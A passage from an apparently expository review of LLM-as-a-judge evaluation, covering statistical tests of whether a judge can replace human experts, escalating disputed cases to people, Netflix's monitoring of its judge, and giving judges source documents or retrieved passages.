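*AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require the same experts to judge every item, which is often impractical. It repeatedly draws a few human verdicts for each item and replaces one of them with the judge's. The judge passes if the members of the mixed panel agree with each other about as much as those of the all-human panel. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Models passed in about half of the real-world setups, and the result depended mainly on the task. Both tests can stop a developer from relying on an unsuitable judge, but they do not make a judge more accurate.

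### Sending uncertain cases to people

If experts can read only some of the outputs, they should read those where the judges are most likely to be wrong. Disagreement between judges is one possible sign of error. The programming study didn't test this approach, but its results allow a rough estimate of how well it would work. After data cleaning, the 14 judges unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid feedback and 26% of the invalid feedback. They unanimously rejected 2% of the invalid feedback.

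Among 1,000 items with 75 invalid ones, the judges would therefore disagree on roughly 440, including about 54 of the invalid ones. Experts who reviewed all 440 would find about 54 faults, compared with about 33 if they reviewed the same number at random. They would never see about 20 faulty items because every judge had accepted them. Escalation makes better use of experts than random review, but in this example they would still have to read nearly half of the items. Using fewer judges would probably reduce the reading but let more faults through.

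At MagicSchool, by contrast, Rohlfs and colleagues record a case at lower priority when repeated runs of a judge give different verdicts, so that analysts see the unanimous rejections first. They don't report how many of the split cases had real faults, so the downside of this choice is unknown.

Netflix avoids the question by discarding doubtful outputs. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) describes how the company uses a judge to screen short AI-written explanations of why a member might like a film. People re-score about 300 explanations a week, retune the judge if its verdicts drift, and approve any change to its rubric. Netflix also compares the judge's reasons for rejecting an explanation with those of human raters, to check that it rejected the explanation for the right reason. This check would be valuable in medicine, where a judge could reject a dangerous answer because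 of its tone.

The weekly sample is small for finding rare faults, though. If 1% of explanations were faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain about three faulty ones, far too few to measure how often the judge misses them. Netflix has published no figures for the gain from this process. Film recommendations also need no professional knowledge, and discarding a doubtful one does little harm, whereas a patient whose answer is discarded still needs advice from someone.

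### Giving the judge specialist sources

A judge can also be given the documents an expert would consult. *LLM Evaluation* (Raja, 2026) gives the example of a support bot that promises 60 days for a return when the company's policy allows 30. A judge given only the answer can't detect the error, however capable it is.

Raja used two judges on articles and code. One read only the finished page and found problems such as jargon and a wrong title. The other also had the source files and logs, and found wrong counts, overstated claims and unsupported explanations. The judges also had different instructions, and Raja had no human labels for the roughly 140 review records, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the sources helped.

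The evidence for retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, is mostly indirect in specialist fields. Expert reference answers greatly improved judging on finance questions, and a judge without the patient's record missed invented weight loss in the Indonesian nutrition study. Retrieval should give some of the same benefit without an expert having to write an answer to each question, but experts would still have to choose the collection and keep it current. An outdated guideline could do real harm, because judges tended to follow false reference answers and models relied too heavily on altered legal documents.

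Retrieval should help a judge that lacks a fact or has learned a false one, but not a judge that already detects the fault and doesn't report it. To test this, specialists could label a set of sound and faulty answers, and the same judge could grade them with no source, with retrieved passages, and with passages chosen by an expert. If the judge did much better with the expert's passages than with the retrieved ones, that would suggest the search is the main problem. If it still accepted faulty answers with the expert's passages, better retrieval would not fix the problem.
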